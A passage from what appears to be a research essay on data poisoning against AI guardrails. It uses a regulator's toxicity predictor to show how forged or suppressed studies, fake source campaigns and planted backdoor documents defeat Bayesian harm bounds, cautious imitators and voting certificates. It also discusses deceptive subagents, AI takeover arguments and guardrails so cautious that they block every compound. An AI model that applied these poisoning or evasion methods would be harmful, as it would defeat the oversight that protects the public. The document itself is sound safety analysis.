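| Posterior after 16 forged studies | 62.3% | 37.3% | 0.36% |

With α set to 0.005 and a prior of 10% on the correct theory, the bound should hold with a probability of about 95%. After the honest studies, the cautious set contains all three theories, the highest estimate of harm is 30%, and the guardrail blocks the release.

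Ten forgeries are enough to make both simpler rules release the compound. The average estimate of harm falls from 13.8% to 2.0%, and the rule for independent data now picks the doubtful theory, which also gives 2%. The cautious set still includes the harmful theory, so a guardrail using that set still blocks release. The sixteenth forgery pushes the harmful theory below the 0.5% cut-off. The highest remaining estimate is then 2%, so the regulator releases a compound with a 30% chance of causing serious harm.

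The theorem allows for misleading results that arise by chance, but forgery is a much more effective way to produce them. The chance that 16 honest studies in a row would find no damage from a harmful compound is about three in 10,000. Making α ten times smaller doesn't help much, since the maker then needs only six more forgeries. If the maker suppresses the four studies that found damage, it needs only three forgeries.

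Statisticians have developed general methods for such attacks. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) steered posteriors toward a distribution of the attacker's choice by deleting some genuine observations and duplicating others. They attacked an "oblivious Bayesian", whose prior and likelihood don't account for the adversary.

An attacker who only wants a compound approved needs less control than that. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, target the decision directly and show that deleting a handful of observations can flip it. They find the most influential records by calculating how strongly each one's log-likelihood varies with the quantity the attacker wants to change. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood,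 which a company outside the regulator might not. A regulator could use the same calculation to find how few records its own decision depends on.

### What the true theory is when an adversary writes the data

In the theorems, τ<sub>true</sub> is the process that produced all the records, including the forged ones. The harmful theory in the example is right about the compound but wrong about where the last 16 studies came from, so the bound stopped applying to that theory when the forging began.

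If no theory in the set describes the forging, more data can make the predictor more certain of a false theory. For independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the real process in relative entropy, a measure of the predictive accuracy lost by using the wrong theory. Suppose the maker adds three forged clean studies for every honest one. Damage then appears in 10% of all records, which is the rate the harmless theory predicts, so the predictor grows more certain of that theory as records accumulate.

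Adding a theory that includes the adversary can restore the bound. Suppose we move 0.1 percentage points of prior probability from the harmful theory to a new one, in which the compound is harmful and the maker forges a clean result for every study after the tenth. A 95% guarantee now needs α to be about 0.00005. After 30 forged clean studies, the new theory's posterior is 44% because it predicted the unbroken run of clean results, so the guardrail blocks the release.

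A more careful forger would report damage in 10% of the fake studies, the rate expected if the compound were harmless. A theory describing this forger makes the same predictions about those studies as the harmless theory, so they cannot change the odds between the two, however many there are. With a prior of 0.1%, the forger theory's posterior would settle at about 3.6%, a figure that depends on the priors and the ten honest studies. A guardrail that averages over the theories would put the chance of harm at 1.2% and release the compound. The cautious set still includes the forger theory, so a guardrail that uses this set would block the compound.

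The same theory also counts against harmless compounds. If makers supply all the studies, its posterior stays at about 0.17%, more than 30 times the cut-off, however many honest clean results come in. The guardrail would then block every compound. The harm bound still holds, but the regulator can approve nothing without evidence that the maker could not have written, such as tests by a public laboratory. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

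The guarantee also depends on the prior probability of the strategy the adversary actually uses, and an adversary who knows the prior can choose a strategy that the designers thought very unlikely. The designers can lower α in response, but this admits more far-fetched theories and blocks more harmless products.

The 2024 paper considers one form of tampering by comparing a theory in which *H* means that harm occurred with one in which *H* means that someone recorded harm. The two agree as long as the recording works. When the recording first fails, the second theory predicts the record better and gains weight. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the cautious set until that failure, so a guardrail could refuse an action that would tamper with the records for the first time. This helps against an agent whose actions the guardrail screens, but not against a company that falsified the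 records before training began.

### Imitating a trusted person

Another approach is to imitate a person who already avoids harm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the same kind of cautious set. Their imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator, the person it copies. Its probability of taking each action is the lowest that any model in the set assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

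For example, suppose one plausible model gives a 70% probability that a safety assessor approves a product, and another gives 40%. The imitator approves with probability 40%, rejects with probability 30% and asks the assessor with probability 30%.

This guarantee also requires the demonstrator's real policy to be among the models. If that policy has prior weight *w*, it stays in the cautious set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The imitator asks questions less often over time. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, though their upper bound on its probability is much higher than its probability under the demonstrator.

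In the toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. This result is encouraging, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a run of this length. With equal priors, it limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>, but that sum could not exceed 32,768 anyway.

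Taking the minimum matters when another system relies on the imitator. Developers often train an agent by reinforcement learning while penalizing it for straying too far from a model that only predicts. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is a less robust safeguard here than a cautious one.

### The argument that imitating humans is safe

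In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue more broadly that imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument does not depend on a particular algorithm. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

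Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, one of which concerns hostile hypotheses. Most of the others involve a goal-seeking part that develops inside the imitator. For example, the imitator may need to plan in order to predict people who plan. They reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out, and that the plans the imitator needs to predict are ordinary human ones. They also argue that an imitator asked to continue a story about an AI takeover would write what a human author would write, and that no human author knows a plan that works.

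A harder case is a hidden subagent that imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter argue that further training would tend to erode the subagent, because its only job during training would be to let the imitation through, and a fixed setting could do that equally well. They admit that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

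Some critics doubt the starting assumption because no person has had a realistic opportunity to take total control, so we can't tell from history what someone would do with one. An imitator that runs as thousands of copies, each working faster than any person, might get such opportunities. This objection is fair, and it means the conclusion depends on how much power people give the imitator.

This conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with Bengio's concern that imitating human text produces unwanted goals. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues regard making an imitator behave well in all contexts as an open problem. But an imitator could lie, cheat and help a company sell poison without coming close to causing extinction.

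### When the demonstrations are forged

Cohen and Hutter assume that humans generated the dataset. If the maker's employees forge records of assessors approving its products, humans still wrote every record, so the argument about extinction is unaffected. But that argument doesn't cover the harm the regulator cares about, because an imitator that approves the compound is now imitating the records faithfully.

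The argument for the safety of imitation weakens when machines write the demonstrations. One of the six arguments against it holds that an imitator might learn to pursue a goal optimally rather than as a human would. Part of the reply is that nobody could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because humans can't recognize them. But an attacker with a highly capable AI agent might be able to supply such actions and label them as human.

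The cautious imitator is also vulnerable, because forged records can stop it from asking for help. Suppose the real assessor approves products of a certain kind 1% of the time, while a rival model predicts that the assessor always approves them. If the correct model and the rival start with equal weight, each forged approval cuts the correct model's weight relative to the rival's by a factor of 100. After eight forgeries, the correct model's weight is below 10<sup>−14</sup>, the cut-off used in the travel example. If every other model in the set also predicts approval, the imitator approves the product without asking anyone. The attack can work even if the eight records are a tiny fraction of the dataset, as long as they make up most of the evidence about that kind of product.

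The theorem on unlikely events also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A maker who can tell when the imitator is choosing the actions can violate this assumption by submitting its worst products only at those times.

Recovering the genuine policy afterwards isn't always possible. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example where no one could identify the clean expert's policy from corrupted demonstrations without further assumptions about the corruption. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish a small set of verified demonstrations from the rest of the data, and gives less weight to records that don't resemble the verified ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the error bounds do not depend on the contamination rate. In the regulator's case, the verified set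 would need to include decisions about the kind of product under attack, or the classifier would have no genuine decisions to compare the forgeries with.

Both the harm bound and the cautious imitator require the true hypothesis to be among those considered, with a large enough prior for the chosen α. For the harm bound, that hypothesis must correctly describe how every record was produced, and the guardrail can't approve anything without some evidence that the adversary cannot influence. The imitator needs a correct model of one demonstrator and genuine records of what that person did. Planted toxicology reports don't alter those records, but if they fool the assessor, the imitator will copy the assessor's mistake.

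An imitator's data is easier to protect than a predictor's. An agency can log its own assessors' decisions and control who writes to the log, but it cannot control who publishes in toxicology journals. But the imitator's judgement is only about as good as the assessors', while LawZero wants a predictor that can also answer questions no human expert can.

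## What learning theory proves about corrupted data

Suppose 1,000 sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 0. Honest operators run 990 of them, and their readings centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker runs the other 10 and makes each report 1,000. The mean moves to about 10. The median moves only to about 0.013, because 10 extra values at the top push the midpoint up by five places.

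If the attacker chose a million instead of 1,000, the mean would move to 10,000 and the median would stay at 0.013. Statisticians call an estimator robust if a small share of bad data can shift it only slightly, however extreme the bad values are. The protection weakens as the attacker's share grows. An attacker with 10% of the sensors can move the median to 0.14, one with 40% can move it to 0.97, and one with more than half can move it to any value. The protection also weakens when there are many quantities to estimate. If each sensor reports 10,000 numbers, an error of 0.013 in every median puts the combined estimate about 1.3 away from the true point. Algorithms published since 2016 largely avoid this growth in error, but they require assumptions about how the clean data are distributed.

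A regulator who can't control what appears in toxicology journals would like a predictor that resists corrupted data as the median does. How close any predictor can come to this depends on what the attacker can do.

### Models of the attacker

The theorems describe an attacker by the fraction of the training data it controls, called the contamination rate η, and by what it may do with that data.

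In Huber contamination, each record comes from an honest source with probability 1 − η and otherwise from a source that the attacker chooses freely but must fix in advance. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the bad records are still chosen at random, but the attacker writes each one after seeing the earlier records.

Under nasty noise, also known as strong contamination, the attacker sees the whole clean dataset and then replaces any records, up to a share η of the total. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) treats malicious noise as additive, so the remaining honest records are still a fair sample. A nasty attacker can remove the honest records that most hinder the attack, much as the compound's maker held back the 8 studies that found damage.

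Random label errors are far easier to handle than adversarial ones. For many kinds of rule, a learner can tolerate them at any rate below one half, because with enough data the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

### The limit for malicious errors

The limit on contamination is much stricter when an attacker chooses the corrupted examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) proved that learning to within an error *e* requires a contamination rate below *e*/(1 + *e*). For an error of 10% the rate must be below 9.1%, and for 1% it must be below 0.99%. This holds for almost any set of candidate rules, even with unlimited data and computing power. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) still gives the same limit.

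The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same data. Take two families of compounds, U and W. In world A, U is toxic and W is harmless. In world B, W is toxic and U is harmless. The learner receives 1,100 examples labelled toxic:

- In world A, 900 come from other families that really are toxic, 100 are honest examples from U, and the attacker has added 100 from W.
- In world B, the same 900 appear, the 100 from W are honest, and the attacker has added the 100 from U.

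The examples labelled harmless follow the same pattern, so in both worlds the learner sees U and W equally often under each label. The attacker controls 100 of the 1,100 records, or 9.1%. To keep its error on toxic compounds below 10%, the learner would have to classify U correctly in world A and W correctly in world B, but it cannot tell from the data which world it is in. Collecting more data from the same sources would not help, because U and W would still appear equally often under each label.

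Kearns and Li also showed that a simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. Given enough data, a rule that disagrees with as few records as possible will probably have an error below *e* if the contamination rate is below *e*/4. The limit is much lower when the learner sees only one kind of example. If toxicity requires a combination of *n* features and the learner sees only toxic compounds, the rate must be below *e*/(*n* − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is 0.1%.

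A pure predictor has one advantage here because it can report probabilities. In the two-world example, it can give both families a 50% chance of being toxic. If the regulator drew verdicts at random with those probabilities, 5% of the verdicts on toxic compounds would be wrong in either world. A learner that must answer yes or no risks getting 10% wrong. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that learners can get this benefit in general, settling a question open since 1999. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee when the attacker controls 10% of the data.

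| Attacker | Yes-or-no answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty noise, and the learner knows how common each kind of case is | 20% | 10% |
| Attacker changes only labels | 20% | 10% |

The improvement from 15% to 10% requires only a trustworthy sample of cases without labels. For example, a regulator might have a reliable register of compounds in use, even if much of what people have written about their toxicity is suspect. Blanc's malicious-noise learner runs efficiently if it can call a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset. No known training method is guaranteed to find that rule for large neural networks.

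### An attacker who cares about one answer

Comment-section attacks might reach 0.13% of web pages. If that share of the training data were planted, then by the malicious-noise formula a yes-or-no learner could still answer about 99.87% of questions correctly. But the attacker needs only one wrong answer, and can use every planted record to get it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) points out that guarantees about average accuracy don't ensure a correct answer on any specific test case.

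In the theory of targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the test case before tampering with the data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that when some candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is *d* × η, up to a constant factor. Here η is the fraction of training examples the attacker can replace, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

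The factor *d* appears because the attacker can concentrate the corruption on one part of the data. Suppose the data cover 100 unrelated families of compounds equally, and the attacker controls 0.1% of all records. If those records all concern one family, they make up 10% of the evidence about it. With 1% of all records, the attacker could replace all the evidence about that family.

If the number of poisoned records grows more slowly than the dataset, the error can still shrink to zero, according to *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021). If the attacker poisons a fixed share of the records, robust learning is impossible for some common classes of rule. The formula doesn't usefully limit the error of large neural networks either, because their VC dimension is typically at least comparable to their number of weights. With a billion weights and one poisoned record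 in a million, *d* × η is 1,000, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

Evidence is usually noisier than this, and noise makes the attack easier. Suppose the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the test case is one more toss. A learner that predicts the majority side is right half the time. Now suppose an attacker who knows the test result can alter up to 150 of the tosses, or 1.5%. That is enough to reverse nearly any majority that arises by chance, so the learner is wrong more than 99% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every learner that doesn't use randomness has a weakness of this kind.

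Learners whose answers change gradually do much better. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomized learner can limit the extra error an attacker causes to about √(*d*η), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and that no learner can improve on this.

The coin also illustrates why. With no attacker, a good learner almost always predicts heads for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and almost never for one that lands heads 40% of the time. Its chance of predicting heads rises by nearly 100 percentage points as the coin's chance of landing heads rises from 40% to 60%. If we divide that range into ten steps of 2 points, the learner's chance of predicting heads must rise by nearly 10 points over at least one step. An attacker who controls 1% of the tosses can make a coin in the middle of that step look like a coin at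 either end, and so push the prediction away from the result of the test toss. This adds roughly 4 points or more to the learner's error.

Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error rate on the data rises. A Bayesian posterior has a similar form but gives every record full weight, which is why 16 forged studies were enough to remove the correct theory in the earlier compound example. Their learner instead limits the total weight of the dataset, so no 1% of it can have much influence. This also means it learns less from uncorrupted records.

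### How much poison a fact can withstand

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean records to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned records for that case in a dataset of *N*. The intuition is that beyond this point, *n* records drawn at random will probably include a poisoned one. They proved the conjecture in several simplified settings, but not for learning in general.

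One of those settings is pure memorization, in which knowing one answer doesn't help with any other. If a million records are spread evenly over 100,000 unrelated compounds, each compound has about 10. A learner has to draw about 100,000 records before it can expect to see one on a given compound, so it can withstand only about 10 poisoned records. By contrast, a learner that could pick up a general pattern from 100 clean records could withstand about 10,000 poisoned ones. In an older result, tolerance also falls as the learner needs more clean examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Kearns and Li gave a general method for adapting a learner that needs *s* clean examples so that it tolerates malicious noise at a rate of roughly log(*s*)/*s*.

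Poorly documented facts are therefore the easiest to attack, and extra data on other subjects may not protect them. This may help explain why 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so more of it adds almost no competing evidence.

As with selective reporting, the attacker doesn't have to lie. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021) studies attackers who add only correctly labelled examples, chosen to mislead the learner about one case. Suppose a predictor judges a new compound by its resemblance to known ones. The maker of a harmful compound could mislead it by publishing accurate results for dozens of harmless compounds with similar structures.

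### When most of the data are bad

Once the attacker controls more than half of the data, no method is guaranteed to find the single right answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 readings are genuine and centre on 0. The attacker puts 300 readings around 50, another 300 around −20, and scatters the last 100. The three groups look alike, so any of them could be the genuine one.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) that a list-decodable learner can still narrow the possibilities to a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a fraction α of the data is honest, the list needs roughly 1/α entries, or about three here (0, 50 and −20). This works because bad data can pull an estimate far from the truth only if they look different from the honest data, and an algorithm can then separate them into their own group.

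Choosing from the list takes a small amount of trusted data, which is called semi-verified learning. In the sensor example, one verified reading of 0.4 would be enough. The compound example would take more data because its candidates are harder to tell apart. With the same damage rates as before (40% for harmful compounds and 10% for harmless ones), four findings of damage in ten tests by a public laboratory would favour "harmful" by about 22 to 1. The number of trusted tests required depends on how similar the candidates are, and the maker can't increase it by putting more copies of the same claim on the web.

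A guardrail could also use the list directly by acting on the candidate that predicts the most harm, much as the Bayesian harm bounds use their cautious set of theories.

### Certificates from voting

A certified defence guarantees that a particular answer will stay the same despite up to a given number of changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi get this guarantee by dividing the records into separate parts, training one model on each part, and having the models vote. A hash function, which is a fixed rule, assigns each record to a part based on that record's content, so adding or deleting a record changes only one part and at most one vote.

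Suppose the regulator trains 100 models in this way and treats a tie as "harmful". On the new compound, 71 models vote "harmful" and 29 vote "harmless". If 21 models switched sides, the vote would be tied at 50 to 50 and the answer would still be "harmful". The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single bad record is enough to control a model's vote, so the certificate covers 21 added or deleted records, half the margin of 42. It covers at most 10 edited records, because an edit removes a record from one part and may put the new version in another.

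The certificate applies even if the regulator's data are already poisoned. If at most 21 of the records are planted or missing, the answer is the same as it would have been with clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against triggers that work only if the training data are poisoned.

However, if the honest literature is mistaken, the vote will be wrong even though it is stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) aims for the stronger guarantee that an answer is correct, but that guarantee depends on the true rule being among those the learner considers.

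Voting also protects the regulator least when there are few studies of the compound, which is when protection is most needed. If only three exist, at most three of the 100 models will be trained on one, and the other 97 will vote from general knowledge. A vote among just three models trained on one study each could withstand only one planted or deleted study, even if all three agreed.

The certificate also counts records, but one lie can spread through many of them. If 30 trade magazines quote one planted report in good faith, its false claim can reach 30 parts and change 30 votes. Keeping everything that depends on the report in the same part solves this. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting certificates to data whose items are linked in networks, but the basic certificate still requires that each poisoned item affect only one part.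 To meet that requirement for web text, someone would have to trace which articles derive from which source.

### How far certificates scale

Most certificates so far concern small image datasets. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against the addition or deletion of more than 500 training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, they certified at least half against nine such changes.

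Some recent work makes certificates tighter by calculating how many altered labels it takes to change each model's vote. If it takes at least five, the 71-to-29 vote above can withstand 109 altered labels instead of 21. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated such thresholds exactly for an idealized network of infinite width. Ten of these models could withstand up to 26.5% more label changes on CIFAR-10, in the median case, than 1,000 models under the standard calculation. The earlier exact method worked only for datasets of a few hundred examples. The new method covers changes to labels but not to images.

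Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify predictions against an attacker who tampers with both training data and test inputs. They train each model on a random sample of the data with added noise. On a version of MNIST containing only 1s and 7s, they certified correct answers for over 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned, provided the attacker altered each image only slightly. An earlier method gave no useful certification when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. Their experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

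*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) provides the first certificates for text generation. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

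Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between changing an answer and producing a particular harmful one. Suppose 300 of 500 models vote "harmful", 150 "unclear" and 50 "harmless". An attacker needs to change 76 votes to make "unclear" win, but 126 to make "harmless" win. The second number is more relevant to the regulator.

These results are impressive for fine-tuning, but they don't cover pretraining data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained network, so a falsehood planted there could affect every vote. Extending the method to pretraining would leave each model with much less data. The largest model in the 250-document experiments had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Dividing that text among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model with only 26 million parameters. Even a unanimous vote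 of 500 models could withstand only about 250 bad records, no more than the number of documents that planted the backdoor.

### Applying the theorems to a general predictor

The learners in these theorems receive labelled examples, and their test cases come from the same source as the clean data. A general predictor such as Scientist AI has to infer facts from reports and answer questions that may never have a recorded answer, so the positive guarantees don't automatically apply to it. It also isn't obvious what the contamination rate would measure. Planted text might make up 0.13% of the whole training set but all of the published studies on one new compound, and the second figure matters more for a question about that compound.

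The negative results describe worst cases. They allow the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the data, and some assume that facts are unrelated. Real facts are connected, so forgeries have to fit with other evidence, but the theorems don't measure how much this helps a model trained on the web.

The two-world argument also applies to a pure predictor, because it doesn't depend on how the predictor learns or whether it has goals. If two worlds would produce the same records with the same probability, those records can't help anyone tell the worlds apart. Contextualization doesn't help, since "the maker reported a clean study" is true in both worlds. A test that the maker can't influence could distinguish them.

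## How a Bayesian predictor weighs reports from untrusted sources

Contextualization records that the maker called the compound harmless, but the regulator needs to know whether it is. The predictor has to infer that from a list of who said what. How well the source labels protect this inference depends on what the predictor assumes about the sources.

### A flood of flat-Earth claims

In LawZero's example of an internet flooded with flat-Earth claims, Fornasiere and colleagues expect each contextualized post to improve the model's understanding of the people who write such posts "without necessarily affecting" its own estimate of the Earth's shape. Bengio and colleagues cite a real example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². They expect the predictor to treat the claim as a hypothesis and give it a negligible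 probability, because it conflicts with the bulk of the data. Knowing who made the claim also helps the predictor weight sources by reliability.

The label alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose that measurements put the odds against a flat Earth at a billion to one, and that the predictor assumes each poster is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each post claiming the Earth is flat multiplies the odds of a flat Earth by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Twenty-five such posts outweigh all the measurements, even if every post is correctly labeled.

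Allowing for a common cause protects the predictor. If it gives even a one-in-a-million chance that a single campaign wrote all the posts regardless of the Earth's shape, no number of unanimous posts can multiply the odds by more than about 9,000, so the probability of a flat Earth stays below about 1 in 110,000. The Earth's shape is also an easy case because surveyors, pilots and satellite operators have made a huge number of measurements, while a new compound has no comparable record.

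### Ten reports about one compound

Suppose nine in ten compounds in a family are harmful, so the prior probability that a new one is harmless is 0.1. Ten reporters call it harmless, and each is right 70% of the time.

If the reports are independent, the calculation is:

- A harmless compound would receive ten such reports with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0282.
- A harmful compound would receive them with probability 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.0000059.
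- The ratio is about 4,784. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of about 532 to 1, so the posterior probability that the compound is harmless is 0.998.

Now suppose there is a 10% prior chance that all ten reports come from one voice, which says "harmless" whatever the truth:

- For a harmless compound, the probability of the ten reports is 0.9 × 0.0282 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1254.
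- For a harmful compound, it is 0.9 × 0.0000059 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1000.
- The ratio is only 1.254. The odds become 0.139 to 1, and the posterior is 0.12.

In the second calculation, the reports mostly change the predictor's estimate of how the reporters are related. The probability that a single source is behind all the reports rises from 10% to 97.5%, and if there is a single source, their agreement carries no information about the compound. The result depends heavily on the prior probability of a single source.

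| Prior chance that the ten reports are one voice | Posterior probability that the compound is harmless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 29.7% |
| 10% | 12.2% |

The regulator's guardrail has a 5% limit, so it would allow the compound only if the chance of a common voice were below about 1 in 6,200. It is hard to see how anyone could justify such a precise figure.

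*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect. In its main example, a laboratory test with a 30% error rate is used to tell whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test come out "British" 90% of the time. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five "British" results in a row and then falls back toward the prior of 50%, because a long unbroken run points to the additive. In the compound example, confidence peaks at 27% after three reports.

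Gunn and colleagues also applied the model to police line-ups, using data from experiments in which witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time. If one line-up in 100 is heavily biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. They see the same idea in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to condemn.

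A forger can avoid this suspicion by planting some disagreement. If nine reports call the compound harmless and one calls it harmful, a source that always reports "harmless" cannot have written all ten, so the posterior rises from 0.12 to 0.99. The predictor must therefore also account for forgers who imitate honest disagreement, who are much harder to detect.

### The cost of suspicion

The predictor's only evidence is the records, so it gives the same answer even if the ten reports are genuine. A harmless compound with ten honest, independent endorsements stays at 0.12, and the guardrail blocks it. A rival company could cause this by making honest sources look coordinated, for instance by posting near-copies of their reports from fake accounts.

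The same trick can also get a dangerous product released. Suppose a different compound has a 1% prior probability of harm, and ten toxicologists, each right 70% of the time, independently warn that it is harmful. Their warnings should raise that probability to 98%. But if the maker can make the warnings look like one law firm's work, so that the predictor gives a 10% chance that they all come from a single source, the probability rises to only 1.3%. That is below the guardrail's limit, so the compound goes on sale.

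Signs of a campaign can themselves be evidence that a compound is harmful. Suppose makers run campaigns for 20% of harmful compounds but only 2% of harmless ones. Ten unanimous endorsements then lower the probability that the first compound is harmless from 10% to 2.6%. A suspicious human reader might reason this way, and a predictor trained on contextualized data could learn to do the same. But a rival could then discredit a good product by running a clumsy campaign in its favour.

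### Telling copies from independent sources

Computer scientists who combine conflicting databases have studied a milder version of this problem, in which sources copy each other without necessarily meaning to deceive. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) argues that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. Two independently compiled atlases will agree on the height of a mountain, but they are unlikely to contain the same misprint.

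Agreement on a false value can be much stronger evidence of copying than agreement on a true one. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two sources, each right 20% of the time, agree on a value that is almost certainly false. With 50 possible wrong values, their agreement multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. By the same formula, if two sources that are each right 80% of the time agree on a value that is 99% likely to be true, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2.

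A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when the question is whether the compound is harmful or harmless, because there is only one wrong answer. If two sources that are each right 70% of the time both give that answer, the odds of copying rise by a factor of less than 3. An identical wrong dose or a repeated misquotation would be better evidence, so contextualization needs to preserve such details.

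The method also depends on identifying which values are false. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes a Bayesian approach from 2009 that starts by taking the majority answer as true. It then estimates which sources copy, gives copiers less weight, and recalculates both the answers and the sources' accuracy. If an adversary supplies most of the sources on one question, the method starts with the planted answer as true. The honest minority then seems to share a mistake, so the method may treat those sources as copiers. Later rounds can correct this if the sources also cover many questions that the adversary has not targeted.

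Sources can also copy from one another in a chain, or several can copy from a source that nobody has identified. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) covers methods for these patterns, including some that use records of who follows and reposts whom on Twitter. Such records are useful against careless copying, but an adversary can arrange for its accounts to have no visible connection.

A reputation for accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose a source has been right on 99 of the 100 claims that the predictor could check. If the predictor expects the same accuracy on the next claim, one report from this source raises the probability that the compound is harmless from 10% to 92%. If the predictor treats two such sources as independent, their matching reports raise it to 99.9%. An adversary can build this record by telling the truth about things it doesn't care about, and then lie once about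 whether the compound is harmless.

### What the records cannot settle

Bayes' rule makes the limit on all these methods explicit. For any two possible worlds,

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the records in world 1 ÷ probability of the records in world 2).

If the ratio is 1, as in the earlier example of the two families of compounds, the odds stay where the prior put them.

In the compound example, the predictor starts with a prior of 0.1 that the compound is harmless. It also assigns a 10% chance that the maker writes all the reports and, to look natural, has 30% of them call the compound harmful, the same share as independent reporters would if it were harmless. As reports accumulate, the predictor can rule out that the compound is harmful and the reports are honest. That leaves two possibilities. Either the compound is harmless (prior 0.1), or it is harmful and the maker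 controls the reports (prior 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that it is harmless settles at 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and more reports don't change it because both possibilities predict the same mix of reports.

An answer of 53% is honest, and it keeps the compound off the market. But it depends on the prior probability of a secret campaign. Scientist AI's prior gives less weight to longer programs, and a world with a secret campaign takes longer to describe than one without. If describing the campaign takes ten extra bits and each bit halves the prior, the chance of a campaign is about 1 in 1,000. The estimated probability of harm then falls to 0.9%, and the guardrail releases the compound. The predictor can use past scandals to estimate how common such campaigns are, but that estimate will leave out the campaigns nobody exposed.

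Bengio and colleagues expect a Bayesian predictor to favour factual explanations because one fact can explain many records. But a paid campaign is also a single cause that explains many reports, so a predictor can tell the two apart by the variety of the evidence but not by the number of reports. A harmful compound should also lead to calls to poison centres, sick workers and damaged cells in unrelated experiments, and its maker would have to fake or suppress all of these.

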